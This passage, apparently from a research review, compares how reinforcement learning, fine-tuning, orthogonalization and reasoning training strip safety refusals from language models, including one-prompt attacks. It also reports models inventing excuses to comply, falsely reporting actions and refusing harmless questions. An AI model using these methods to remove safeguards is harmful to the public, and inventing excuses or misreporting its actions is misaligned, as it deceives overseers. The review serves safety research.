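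Suppose a model refuses a request 90% of the time, complies in its usual style 8% of the time and complies in an unfamiliar style 2% of the time. If training removes the refusals and keeps the two styles in the same proportion, their probabilities become 80% and 20%, and the divergence from the original model is log 10, or 2.3. If the model instead learns to use only the unfamiliar style, it also complies every time, but the divergence is log 50, or 3.9. Reinforcement learning tends towards the first outcome because it can reward only answers that the model already gives.

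Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested this idea on harmless tasks. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, with dozens of settings for each method. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill and left scores on unrelated tests almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning improved it but lowered those scores. The KL divergence on the new task predicted how much a model forgot, accounting for 96% of the variation in a small image-recognition network and 71% in the language models. They then trained a model to imitate answers from one already trained with reinforcement learning, and it forgot no more than that model had. The choice of training answers therefore mattered more than the algorithm. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise attributes the advantage of reinforcement learning to training on the model's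 own answers rather than to the method's other features.

Two later studies dispute this. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, repeated some of the earlier experiments with gentler supervised training. In one case, the model scored 1.03 percentage points lower on the new task but retained 9.27 points more on the old ones. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) compared distillation on a model's own answers with distillation on a teacher's. With a low learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), average scores on unrelated tasks changed by at most 1.3 points. With a high one, they dropped by 11 to 14 points, and the source of the answers mattered much less. Supervised fine-tuning's reputation for causing damage may therefore come partly from overly aggressive training.

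### HarmRLVR on five models

*HarmRLVR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to attack three instruction-tuned models and two reasoning models, training them on 64 harmful requests without example answers. The title refers to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is misleading because the reward came from a language model that scored each answer, not from a program that checked it.

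They tested the models on 820 other harmful requests from two collections. GPT-4o mini rated each reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. For comparison, they also trained each model to imitate harmful answers to the same 64 requests. The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over the two collections.

| Model | Type | Original | After supervised attack | After reinforcement attack |
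|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Instruction-tuned | 1.8% | 84.3% | 96.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction-tuned | 5.6% | 87.2% | 97.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Instruction-tuned | 2.5% | 79.6% | 94.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, Llama 8B | Reasoning | 29.0% | 84.5% | 96.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 5.4% | 89.7% | 94.1% |

Reinforcement learning scored higher on every model, with an average of 96.0% against 85.0%. The final scores were similar for the instruction-tuned models (96.5%) and the reasoning models (95.3%). Their starting points differed because the distilled DeepSeek model had little safety training and already gave the most harmful kind of answer to more than a quarter of the requests. Qwen3-8B is the better test because it was a reasoning model that initially refused harmful requests, and it lost nearly all of those refusals.

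The gap between the two attacks looks smaller in the average ratings, which were 4.81 out of 5 after the supervised attack and 4.94 after reinforcement learning. Most replies that missed the top rating therefore came close to it. Liu and colleagues observed that the supervised models often attached disclaimers to harmful answers, while the models trained with reinforcement learning answered as if the request were routine. A disclaimer could plausibly keep an answer from getting a 5 without making it less useful to a criminal.

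### Qwen3-8B with its chain of thought on and off

Liu and colleagues' most informative result for reasoning models comes from a smaller test on Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without a chain of thought. They rewarded only the final answer and used a weaker attack than in their main experiment. The attack's success rate was 69.7% with the chain of thought on and 91.5% with it off.

This comparison used the same model, requests and grader, so it is much better evidence than a comparison of Qwen3 with Llama. The chain of thought evidently made the attack less effective, but it did not preserve many refusals. With the chain of thought on, the average rating was still 4.39 out of 5, so the replies without a top rating averaged about 3. At most a tenth of all replies can have received a 1, the rating for an outright refusal. Most of the effect therefore came from weaker or more hesitant answers.

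The difference has several possible causes. Safety training may have taught Qwen3 to raise ethical objections in its chain of thought, which make a compliant answer less likely. The reward may also have had a weaker effect, because one score for a short answer had to guide the training of a much longer text. Liu and colleagues also capped the length of replies, so a long chain of thought may have left less room for the answer. The size of the difference is uncertain because they reported only one figure for each condition. Leaving the chain of thought on did not stop a stronger version of the attack, which produced the 94.1% in the table.

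The two attacks changed the chain of thought in different ways. In the original models, the chain of thought often considered whether the request was ethical and led up to a refusal. After supervised fine-tuning, it was empty, much like that of the FAR.AI variant that had stopped reasoning. After reinforcement learning, it was still present but dealt with how best to carry out the request. These observations come from reading examples, and Liu and colleagues did not report how often each pattern occurred.

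This affects how to read the Qwen3-8B results in the table. If the supervised attack emptied the chain of thought, its 89.7% comes from a model that answers directly. That figure is close to the 91.5% that reinforcement learning achieved with the chain of thought switched off. Reinforcement learning's 94.1% comes from a model that still reasons. So the two attacks may differ more in whether the model still reasons afterwards than in how many refusals they remove.

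Huang and colleagues found a similar reversal in gpt-oss-20b. Its chain of thought led to refusals before the attack and to compliance afterwards, even though only the final answer was rewarded. They called this surprising, but the training formula may explain it. The formula applies an answer's advantage to every token the model wrote, including the chain of thought. Reasoning that ends in a rewarded answer therefore becomes more probable along with the answer, even if the grader never reads the reasoning.

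### GRP-Obliteration: one training prompt, fifteen models

Microsoft's *GRP-Obliteration* (Russinovich, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used even less data. It trained fifteen models of 7 to 20 billion parameters on a single harmful request, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The request was fairly mild and did not mention violence, crime or sex, but the models still became more compliant with all kinds of harmful requests.

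The clearest example is gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had trained to reason about written safety rules. Its attack success rate on SORRY-Bench rose from 13% to 93%. Before the attack, the rate was zero in 25 of the 44 harm categories. Afterwards, it was at least 60% in all of them, though the figures for single categories are rough because each has only about ten requests. This supports the view that refusal is one general behavior, as Qi and colleagues' results on supervised fine-tuning had suggested.

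An independent experiment had similar results. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on eight requests from a single category at a time. Across sixteen categories, the resulting models averaged about 4.6 out of 5 for harmfulness, and they scored only slightly lower outside the category they had trained on.

Russinovich and colleagues did not draw a separate conclusion about reasoning models, but their detailed results allow a comparison. The fifteen models include two pairs from Mistral's Ministral 3 family, each with an instruction-tuned and a reasoning version of the same size. The table shows results for these four models before and after training on the single request. The first column of results averages the scores on the study's five safety tests, including StrongREJECT.

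| Model | Average of five safety tests | StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 12% → 86% | 0.08 → 0.61 |
| Ministral 3 8B, reasoning | 25% → 79% | 0.11 → 0.53 |
| Ministral 3 14B, instruction-tuned | 11% → 88% | 0.06 → 0.69 |
| Ministral 3 14B, reasoning | 41% → 86% | 0.25 → 0.57 |

The reasoning versions started out less safe than the instruction-tuned versions but ended up slightly less harmful. The second difference deserves little weight. Before any attack, the two reasoning versions scored 35% and 55% on grade-school mathematics, compared with 85% for both instruction-tuned versions. Models trained to reason should do better than that, so the test probably cut off or misread their replies. The safety tests may have had the same problem.

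The full set of models shows no clear difference either. On the average of the five tests, the seven instruction-tuned models ended between 76% and 90%, and the eight reasoning models (counting Qwen3) between 79% and 90%. Their starting points varied far more, from 3% to 19% for the instruction-tuned models and from 3% (gpt-oss-20b) to 59% (one of the distilled DeepSeek models) for the reasoning models. The amount of safety a model lost therefore depended mainly on how much its developer had trained into it.

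Microsoft added in its own account of the work that current safety training does reduce harmful answers in ordinary use. But it said safety can disappear when someone adapts a model, so developers should test for it again afterwards.

### The strength of the supervised baseline

GRP-Obliteration cannot show whether reinforcement learning beats supervised fine-tuning, because Russinovich and colleagues compared it only with methods that edit a model's weights directly. HarmRLVR compares the two with some care. Liu and colleagues tried several learning rates for the supervised attack on Llama 3, and for both methods they stopped training when each model was most harmful.

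That choice of stopping point is a fair way to find the most harmful supervised model, but not the best compromise between harm and ability, so Joshi and colleagues' criticism applies. The supervised attack lowered average accuracy on three fairly easy tests by 12 points for Llama 3 and 14 for Llama 3.1, and a gentler version might have avoided much of the loss. The other three models had no such loss. Liu and colleagues measured a KL divergence on harmful requests of 0.18 after the supervised attack and 0.03 after reinforcement learning. This fits the theory about a model's own answers, but the choice of stopping point may have widened the gap.

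Another weakness of the supervised attack is that it trained on answers written by a different model, so it could only be as good as those answers. If they contained disclaimers, the attacked models would have learned those too.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a stricter comparison in *Token Buncher*. They gave the reinforcement learning and supervised attacks similar computing resources, and tried three strengths of supervised training on each of three instruction-tuned models. Reinforcement learning was more effective throughout, though not always by much. On the HarmBench requests, a safety classifier judged 45% of Qwen2.5 7B's replies harmful after reinforcement learning and 44% after the strongest supervised attack. A larger language model gave the same two sets of replies average scores of 9.0 and 7.0. On the StrongREJECT requests, the classifier judged 79% and 68% of replies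 harmful, respectively.

The supervised attack that nearly matched reinforcement learning on HarmBench badly damaged the model, cutting its score on grade-school mathematics from 89% to 49%. The gentlest supervised attack left that score at 88% but produced harmful replies to only 23% of the HarmBench requests. Reinforcement learning produced harmful replies to 45% with no loss in mathematics. This is the best evidence that reinforcement learning has a real advantage, but Feng and colleagues kept the number of passes through the data fixed, so they did not test every way of making supervised training gentler.

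Kabir and Tiganj repeated HarmRLVR's design on two of its models, and both attacks came close to the maximum harmfulness rating. They also found less damage from reinforcement learning, but acknowledge that they did not fully match the training of the two attacks. These studies make it likely that reinforcement learning does less damage to a model for the same loss of refusals. They don't establish how large this advantage is over a supervised attack tuned both to remove refusals and to limit damage.

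### What the graders reward

HarmRLVR used one language model to score answers during training and a different one to score them in the final test. Liu and colleagues separated the two to avoid bias, but both graders used the same policy and nearly the same descriptions of each rating. Reinforcement learning trained the models to satisfy those descriptions, while the supervised attack did not use them. Some of the 11-point gap between the two attacks may therefore come from training on nearly the same criteria used in the test.

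A check against human raters only partly supports GPT-4o mini's ratings. On 50 replies, the raters and GPT-4o mini gave the same rating 43 times and were within one point 48 times. The success rate depends on ratings of 5, which GPT-4o mini gave to only ten of these replies, and the raters agreed with nine. Because the raters followed the same written criteria, the check shows that GPT-4o mini applied those criteria much as people would, but not whether the harmful answers were correct.

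Kabir and Tiganj provide evidence that many replies that comply with harmful requests do not contain valid harmful content. They measured how often models complied and how often the harmful content in their replies also passed a validity check. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5 7B complied with 74% of requests and passed the check on 56%. After supervised fine-tuning, it complied with 67% and passed on 54%, so reinforcement learning led by seven points on compliance but only two on validity. For Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning's lead on validity remained large, at 66% against 31%.

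Models trained to comply did so even when the task was impossible. Their output included false reports of actions they had no tools to carry out. When asked about things that don't exist, they invented information in 97% to 99% of cases, compared with 61% for the original Qwen model and 16% for the original Llama. The supervised models invented information almost as often. A grader that rewards confident, detailed compliance can't easily distinguish invention from knowledge, so training reinforces both.

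How harmful gpt-oss-20b appears after GRP-Obliteration depends heavily on the grader. On three tests, a safety classifier counted between 91% and 96% of its replies as harmful, while its average StrongREJECT score was 0.46. The two measures used different requests and scales, but a model can evidently produce unsafe text almost every time and still give answers of middling quality.

### Reversing the reward

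Liu and colleagues claim that further training cannot undo the damage. They retrained the attacked Llama 3 on the same 64 requests, but reversed the reward so that refusals scored highest. The attack success rate fell only from 96.9% to 96.5%, while accuracy on ordinary tasks fell from 81% to 53%. The same procedure cut the unaltered distilled DeepSeek model's attack success rate from 29.0% to 0.4%, with almost no loss of accuracy. The researchers concluded that there is a basic asymmetry between removing safety and restoring it.

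A less dramatic explanation is that the group-relative method needs answers of different quality to compare, and a model that almost always complies rarely produces them. If it complies fully 97% of the time and its answers are independent, all four answers in a group will comply fully in about 89% of cases. Those answers get the same score, so the model learns nothing from them. This problem also arises in ordinary use of the method. In one training run described in *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (2026), only 301 of 1,136 groups provided any training signal. The distilled DeepSeek model still refused some requests, so its groups contained refusals that training could reward.

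The same formula may explain the collapse in accuracy. Because it divides by the standard deviation, a group with scores of 0, 0, 0 and 0.1 produces the same advantages as one with 0, 0, 0 and 1. When nearly all answers are alike, a trivial difference or a grader's mistake can therefore affect training as much as a real refusal would. Liu and colleagues did not test either explanation.

Their result covers one attacked model and one method of repair, which is too little to show that the damage is permanent. They did not try the obvious alternative, training the model to imitate refusals, which would not require the model to produce refusals on its own. Kabir and Tiganj's experiments also suggest that much of the safety training survives. Their models still judged harmful requests to be harmful after reinforcement learning. When a prompt told the models to reflect on safety before answering,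 the average harmfulness rating fell from 5.0 to 1.0 for Qwen and from 5.0 to 2.7 for Llama. An attacker would leave out such a prompt, but the models had not lost the ability to refuse.

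## Refusals lost when a model is trained to reason on harmless data

Training a model to solve problems in mathematics, science or code can remove many of its refusals even when the training data contain nothing harmful. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured this on s1.1-32B, whose developers had trained Alibaba's instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on about 1,000 worked problems. Given 1,000 harmful requests, the original model gave harmful answers to 16.7% and s1.1-32B to 60.4%. This rise is larger than the one Qi and colleagues found with ordinary instruction data, though the models and graders differ.

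The weak refusals of so many reasoning models have three possible explanations. The developer may never have given the model safety training. Reasoning training may have overwritten the model's earlier refusals. Or the model may still tend to refuse, but write arguments for complying in its chain of thought. The published evidence supports each explanation for some models, and often more than one for the same model.

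### Models that never had safety training

In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested twelve reasoning models, including R1 and all six models distilled from it. They graded replies with Llama Guard, a safety classifier that agreed with human labels on 88.2% of 272 replies, while searching for refusal phrases agreed on 70.2%. The classifier read the chain of thought as well as the answer. The table shows the share of StrongREJECT requests that got a safe reply, first in normal use and then with an empty chain of thought, which made the model answer immediately.

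| Distilled student | Starting model | Safe replies, normal use | Safe replies, reasoning skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math, not instruction-tuned | 19.2% | 95.2% |
| 7B | Qwen2.5-Math, not instruction-tuned | 36.4% | 99.7% |
| 8B | Llama 3.1 base | 46.6% | 99.7% |
| 14B | Qwen2.5 base | 42.8% | 99.7% |
| 32B | Qwen2.5 base | 50.5% | 99.7% |
| 70B | Llama 3.3 Instruct | 55.3% | 99.7% |

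R1, which is far larger than its students and had the safety training they lacked, gave safe replies to 84.7% of the requests. The lack of safety training is the obvious explanation for the five smaller students' low scores in normal use.

The last column complicates this explanation, because a model with no safety training should not become almost perfectly safe when it skips its reasoning. The students must have learned some refusals, perhaps from the roughly 200,000 samples in DeepSeek's training set that were not reasoning problems, but failed to apply them after a long chain of thought.

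The effect is smaller than the table suggests, because an empty chain of thought can't contain anything unsafe. When Jiang and colleagues graded the chain of thought and the answer separately across the R1 family, 63.5% of the StrongREJECT answers were safe, but only 41.1% of replies were safe in both parts. Llama Guard also passes useless answers, because it checks whether a reply is unsafe, not whether it is a refusal. Even so, a rise from about 64% to nearly 100% is large. An unsafe answer followed a safe chain of thought in only 1.7% of cases, so nearly all the unsafe answers followed unsafe reasoning.

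### Refusals overwritten by reasoning training

A study can show that reasoning training removes refusals only if the model refused beforehand. Among the models distilled from R1, only the 70-billion-parameter one started from a model that did. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o compare its replies with those of the original Llama model, using 350 pairs selected with the safety classifier. GPT-4o judged the original safer in 45.7% of pairs and the distilled model safer in 32.3%. When the distilled model was compared with the Llama base model, GPT-4o judged it safer in 76.6% of pairs. Distillation therefore seems to have removed some, but not all, of Llama's safety training.

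The loss of refusals also varies with the training. Two other models in the study, QwQ and Sky-T1, started from the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B. QwQ gave safe replies to 97.1% of the StrongREJECT requests and Sky-T1 to 51.4%. Huang and colleagues found a similar spread when they added LIMO, a third reasoning model trained from the same Qwen model, which gave harmful answers to 29.5% of their requests, about half of s1.1's rate. A model can evidently learn to reason without losing its refusals. These comparisons can't show which difference in training preserved QwQ's refusals, or whether its developers included safety data.

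In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of different training methods. They compared five instruction-tuned models with ten reasoning models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, trained by imitating worked reasoning (the s1.1 models), by reinforcement learning, or by distillation from R1. Of the reasoning models, they tested only the distilled ones on harmful requests. These replied safely 20% of the time, compared with 80% for the instruction-tuned models. They measured other kinds of behaviour in all three types of reasoning model. The table gives the averages.

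| Measure | Instruction-tuned | Imitation | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score (0 to 100), neutral instructions | 18 | 42 | 31 | 20 |
| Toxicity score, instructions to avoid toxic content | 13 | 41 | 21 | 14 |
| Stereotyped replies under a general jailbreak | 2% | 7% | 11% | 9% |
| Refusals of harmless moral questions | 1% | 83% | 16% | 32% |
| Private details leaked after examples of withholding them | 22% | 83% | 14% | 5% |

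The imitation group did worst on four of the five measures. All three groups produced more stereotypes and refused more harmless questions than the instruction-tuned models, but the distilled models leaked fewer private details. Reasoning training can therefore make a model refuse more harmless requests and fewer harmful ones.

Some of these refusals are probably failures to follow the required format. The smallest s1.1 model "refused" every short moral question when asked directly and none after seeing five examples, which is hard to explain as caution. It also solved fewer mathematics problems than the Qwen original, so its training had damaged it without improving its reasoning. The averages also obscure the mixed effect of distillation on toxicity scores, which rose relative to the matched instruction-tuned model in two cases and fell in the other two.

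The study's groups also don't separate the effects of the training methods. DeepScaleR, one of the three models in the reinforcement learning group, started from the 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. The other two belong to Alibaba's Qwen3 family, whose small models gained much of their reasoning ability through distillation. DeepScaleR's toxicity score was 23.6, compared with 23.3 for the distilled model it started from, so reinforcement learning on mathematics added almost no toxicity. In the distilled group, Kini and colleagues compared most models with instruction-tuned models of the same size and family, but the SafeChain table shows that DeepSeek had not started from those models. Part of the fall from 80% to 20% is therefore a difference between two lines of models rather than a loss within one.

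### Why a large change in behaviour has two readings

Kini and colleagues propose that reasoning training changes a model's behaviour broadly, including its refusals. They measured the change with the KL divergence described in the previous section. On harmless moral questions, the divergence from the instruction-tuned model was 410 for the smallest s1.1 model, 27 for the distilled student and 19 for DeepScaleR. Instruction tuning had shifted the Qwen base model by only 9. The model with the largest divergence also tended to behave worst, which fits the idea that training had overwritten its earlier behaviour.

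A reasoning model's reply has two parts, however, a chain of thought *z* and an answer *y*, and the divergence is the sum of a term for each:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\text{new}(z,y)\,\|\,\text{old}(z,y)\big) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\text{new}(z)\,\|\,\text{old}(z)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{new}}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\text{new}(y \mid z)\,\|\,\text{old}(y \mid z)\big)\Big]$$

Suppose the new model diverges from the old one by an average of 0.1 per token. The total divergence is then 400 over a 4,000-token chain of thought and 10 over a 100-token answer. The total can therefore be large even if both models would give the same answer after reading the same chain of thought. In that case, training would have left the refusals intact, and the model would have stopped refusing because its reasoning had changed. A large divergence can't distinguish this from training that overwrote the refusals.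 Kini and colleagues call the measure diagnostic rather than causal.

### Self-jailbreaking

The text that models write before they comply gives more direct evidence. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) examined nine open-weight reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, including three s1.1 models, two distilled DeepSeek models, and models from Microsoft and Nvidia. Some had learned to reason by imitation, some by reinforcement learning, and one by both.

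Yong and Bach noticed that the chain of thought often supplied an excuse that the user had not given. For example, when asked how to steal customers' card details, a model might assume that the user was a security professional testing a shop's defences. Other chains of thought treated the request as hypothetical, fictional or educational, pointed to a possible benefit, or speculated about a legal exception. These excuses resemble the jailbreak prompts that people write, but the model produced them itself in response to a plain request.

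The reasoning models gave harmful answers to between 60% and 95% of 313 StrongREJECT requests, compared with fewer than 5% for the instruction-tuned models. Between 20% and 60% of the reasoning models' harmful answers, depending on the model, followed a chain of thought with at least one such excuse. GPT-5 identified the excuses with 93.9% precision and 93.0% recall, measured against 250 chains of thought labelled by hand.

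The harmfulness figures are high partly because the threshold was low. GPT-5 rated answers from 1 to 5, and every rating above 1 counted as harmful, including mostly unhelpful answers with one useful detail. Yong and Bach also limited the chain of thought to 500 tokens. This may have cut off some reasoning that would have ended in a refusal, since Jiang and colleagues found that forcing distilled models to think for longer made them safer. The 70-billion-parameter student's share of safe replies on StrongREJECT rose from 55.3% to 86.9%.

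The comparison also attributes too much to reasoning training for three of the nine models. The two distilled DeepSeek models did not start from instruction-tuned models, and Nvidia's model descends from another distilled model. The s1.1 models provide cleaner evidence because they did start from instruction-tuned models. Yong and Bach searched the roughly 1,000 s1.1 training examples for typical excuse phrases, such as "maybe the user" and "hypothetical", and found none, so the model had not simply copied its excuses from the reasoning data.

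### Greater compliance and lower perceived harm

Yong and Bach propose that reasoning training makes the model more compliant in general, and that the excuses then lower its internal estimate of how harmful the request is. The models could still recognise harmful requests. In more than 85% of the cases with an excuse, the chain of thought had correctly called the request harmful or illegal. When asked directly, the models labelled 95% to 99% of the StrongREJECT requests unsafe. This second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because every request in the test was harmful and a model that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 100%.

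To test the two causes, Yong and Bach looked at activations, the numbers that a model computes in each layer as it processes text. They had the original Qwen model answer the same questions under opposite instructions, such as always helping and always declining, and used the difference in average activations as a "compliance" direction. They found a "perceived harmfulness" direction in the same way, by instructing the model to label questions harmful or harmless. The two directions had little in common, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. The score for a direction at layer *l* is

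$$\frac{\langle h_l, v_l \rangle}{\lVert V \rVert}$$

where *h* stands for the model's activations, *v* for the direction at that layer, and *V* for the directions at all layers joined together.

The compliance score at the end of a harmful request, before the model had written a word, was strongly negative for the original 7-billion-parameter Qwen and strongly positive for the s1.1 model made from it. The excuses can't have caused this difference, since they come later. The difference shows a change in the weights, which supports the overwriting explanation, although the study is best known for its evidence of arguing. Training seems to have overwritten the tendency to decline, not the ability to recognise harm.

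To test the effect of the excuses themselves, Yong and Bach used 102 hand-labelled cases. They stopped the model at an excuse and had it rewrite the sentence until the excuse was gone, leaving everything before it unchanged. The original sentences raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the harmfulness score by 2.9, while the rewritten ones changed the scores by only −0.2 and +0.1. Because the earlier text was identical, this is good evidence that the excuses caused the internal changes. However, Yong and Bach compared only the internal scores and did not count how many replies became refusals once the excuse was gone.

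A further test examined the answers. When the researchers did not intervene, about 90% of the answers after an excuse at least outlined how to carry out the request. The more they strengthened the harmfulness direction just after the excuse, the more often the model refused, so it could still refuse late in its reasoning. However, this analysis covers mainly one model, and many harmful answers in the wider test followed no recognisable excuse.

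In *AdvChain*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied chains of thought from R1's 7-billion-parameter student that began safely but led to a harmful answer. They had GPT-4o rate each step from 1 (safe) to 5 (clearly harmful). The average rating started below 1.5 and often exceeded 4 by the end, even in a version of the model with extra safety training. The researchers call this a snowball effect, in which a small error grows. But the average can rise smoothly even if each chain turns harmful suddenly, provided the chains do so at different steps. Selecting only chains that went from safe to harmful also guaranteed a rise, so the experiment shows that reasoning can drift towards harm but not how often it does.

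These results seem to conflict with the reinforcement learning attack on Qwen3-8B, which was less effective with the chain of thought on. The results probably differ because Qwen3-8B often raised ethical objections in its chain of thought before the attack, whereas the s1.1 models had learned to reason from problems that gave them no practice in refusing.

### Fifty examples of safety reasoning

If reasoning training weakens refusals because its data contain no requests that should be refused, adding a few such requests might prevent the loss. Yong and Bach retrained the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 model from the original Qwen, adding 50 examples to the usual 1,000 problems. Each example contained a harmful request and reasoning about it based on written safety rules. The retrained model gave harmful answers to 4.9% of StrongREJECT requests, compared with 80.2% without the added examples. Its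 scores on mathematics and difficult science questions did not fall. A Llama model trained on the same mixture gave harmful answers to 8.1% of requests, compared with 81.7% without the examples.

The protection was weaker against jailbreak prompts. On a large collection of them, the retrained Qwen still gave harmful answers 19.7% of the time, compared with 90.7% for the ordinary s1.1 model.

About 37% of the retrained model's safe replies still contained an excuse in the chain of thought, but the model refused anyway. Its compliance score had dropped, which suggests that an excuse leads to a harmful answer mainly when the model is already inclined to comply. For the s1.1 models, overwriting and arguing are therefore best seen as two parts of one failure. Training reduces the tendency to refuse, and the chain of thought then often removes what is left of it. For R1's smaller students, the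 problem is closer to a few refusals that never became reliable during long reasoning.

### What safety training costs a reasoning model

Most developers of open reasoning models, or others, add safety training to a finished model instead of retraining it on a better mixture of data. This can damage the model's reasoning. Huang and colleagues trained three 32-billion-parameter models on 1,000 examples of refusals, changing all the weights. One version of the data had the same short thought before every refusal, and the other had long chains of thought from the SafeChain collection. The table shows the share of harmful answers, followed by accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

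| Reasoning model | Before safety training | After direct refusals | After refusals with long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 60.4% / 58.6% | 0.8% / 35.4% | 30.8% / 51.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, Qwen 32B | 50.7% / 55.6% | 6.3% / 40.4% | 42.1% / 54.5% |
| LIMO 32B | 29.5% / 49.5% | 1.2% / 34.8% | 30.5% / 41.4% |

Training on direct refusals made all three models much safer but lowered their GPQA scores by 15 to 23 points. Averaged over GPQA and two mathematics tests, s1.1's accuracy fell from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the 40.8% of the Qwen model that had not been trained to reason at length. Training on refusals with long reasoning lowered s1.1's average only to 56.3%, but it halved the model's harmful answers, whereas direct refusals almost eliminated them. LIMO did worst with this method, losing eight points on GPQA and becoming no safer. Huang and colleagues call the loss of reasoning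 ability a "safety tax".

Jiang and colleagues reported that their SafeChain data improved safety without this loss of reasoning ability. R1's 7-billion-parameter student went from 36.4% to 53.4% safe replies after training on the data, and its score on a recent coding test barely moved, from 39.3% to 39.6%. Training on GPT-3.5's short answers to the same instructions raised safe replies to 95.2% but cut the coding score to 14.5%. Both studies found that short answers improve safety more than long reasoning does, but also damage reasoning ability more. Their different results for long reasoning may come from the choice of models. R1's 70-billion-parameter student wrote the SafeChain answers, so they resemble what other R1 students would write. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the R1 student also lost only one point on GPQA after training on the same kind of data. This fits the finding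 from reinforcement learning that training a model on text close to its own tends to change it less.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, argue that safety training weakens reasoning because it changes too much of the model. They took three models distilled from R1, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and trained them on the direct refusals that had harmed reasoning most in *Safety Tax*. They then compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on mathematics, science and coding tests. Full fine-tuning again made the models safe but weakened their reasoning. LoRA made them about as safe and kept their reasoning close to its original level, with small losses in science for the 7-billion-parameter model and in mathematics and coding for the 14-billion-parameter model.

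The size of the change to the weights offers an explanation. Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured its stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions over which a change is spread. Full fine-tuning of the largest student produced a stable rank of about 40 to 100 in most layers, while LoRA with a rank of 1 was enough to teach refusals. The other directions were unnecessary for safety and could interfere with reasoning. In a simplified mathematical model, they derive the approximate relation

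$$\text{loss of the old ability} \propto \frac{\text{rank beyond what the new task needs}}{\text{number of dimensions the old ability uses}}$$

If refusing needs one direction, an adapter of rank 8 has seven others that refusal doesn't need. The formula predicts that these seven would do half as much damage to an ability spread over 200 dimensions as to one spread over 100. On this account, a small adapter does little damage to reasoning because reasoning uses many dimensions. An early version of the study found little difference between ranks 1, 4 and 8, but rank 64 lowered both science scores and safety.

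Some of the apparent loss of reasoning may come from unnecessary refusals. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that fully fine-tuned models often declined ordinary coding tasks, and that a common test missed these refusals because it supplied the start of each answer. A model that refuses to write a harmless program scores zero on that task even if it is still able to write it. Training on refusals that all contain the same short thought could also teach a model to stop reasoning in general. Neither study measured how much of the loss came from refusing, from thinking less or from a real decline in ability.

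The trade-off therefore looks like a result of particular training methods, not an unavoidable consequence of making a model safe. Both LoRA and Yong and Bach's 50 added examples largely avoided it. No study here compares the two on the same model, and Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not test jailbreak prompts or s1.1-32B, the model that had suffered the largest loss. Their result may not carry over to ordinary instruction-tuned models, because LoRA lost its advantage when they gave one the same kind of safety training. Their theory predicts this if following instructions uses fewer dimensions than reasoning does.

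## Direct comparisons of instruction-tuned and reasoning models

Reasoning training can weaken a model's refusals before anyone attacks it, so a fair comparison has to apply the same attack to both kinds of model and account for how readily each refused beforehand. Halloran (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, altered three instruction-tuned and three reasoning models in two ways. Xu, Gardiner and Belguith (2025), in *The Dark Deep Side of DeepSeek*, fine-tuned one model of each kind. Their results seem to disagree. Halloran's reasoning models lost a smaller share of their refusals than the instruction-tuned models did, while Xu and colleagues' reasoning model changed more than their instruction-tuned one. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how readily the models refused before they were altered.

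### Halloran's six models

Halloran applied both jailbreak-tuning and weight orthogonalization to every model. For jailbreak-tuning, Halloran mixed a small share of harmful examples containing jailbreaks into mostly harmless text. Orthogonalization edits the weights without training so that the model can no longer write along its refusal direction, a direction in its internal activations associated with refusing. A small model trained on the StrongREJECT criteria graded the replies. The table gives the refusal rates, with averages for each type in the last two rows.

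| Model | Type | Original | After jailbreak-tuning | After orthogonalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 99.4% | 24.6% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | Reasoning | 81.2% | 34.8% | 70.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 98.4% | 24.9% | 9.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, Llama 8B | Reasoning | 45.4% | 21.7% | 26.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Listed as instruction-tuned | 80.5% | 50.8% | 22.4% |
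| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, Qwen 14B | Reasoning | 39.3% | 28.8% | 26.5% |
| Average | Instruction-tuned | 92.8% | 33.4% | 23.7% |
| Average | Reasoning | 55.3% | 28.4% | 41.1% |

Both methods lowered the refusal rate of all six models. Jailbreak-tuning removed more refusals in three models, and orthogonalization removed more in the other three. Halloran reports that jailbreak-tuning produced an average relative reduction in refusals of 62.3% in the instruction-tuned models and 45.3% in the reasoning models. For orthogonalization, the reductions were 74.4% and 29.3%, respectively. By this measure, the reasoning models look more resistant to both methods.

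### Smaller falls from lower starting points

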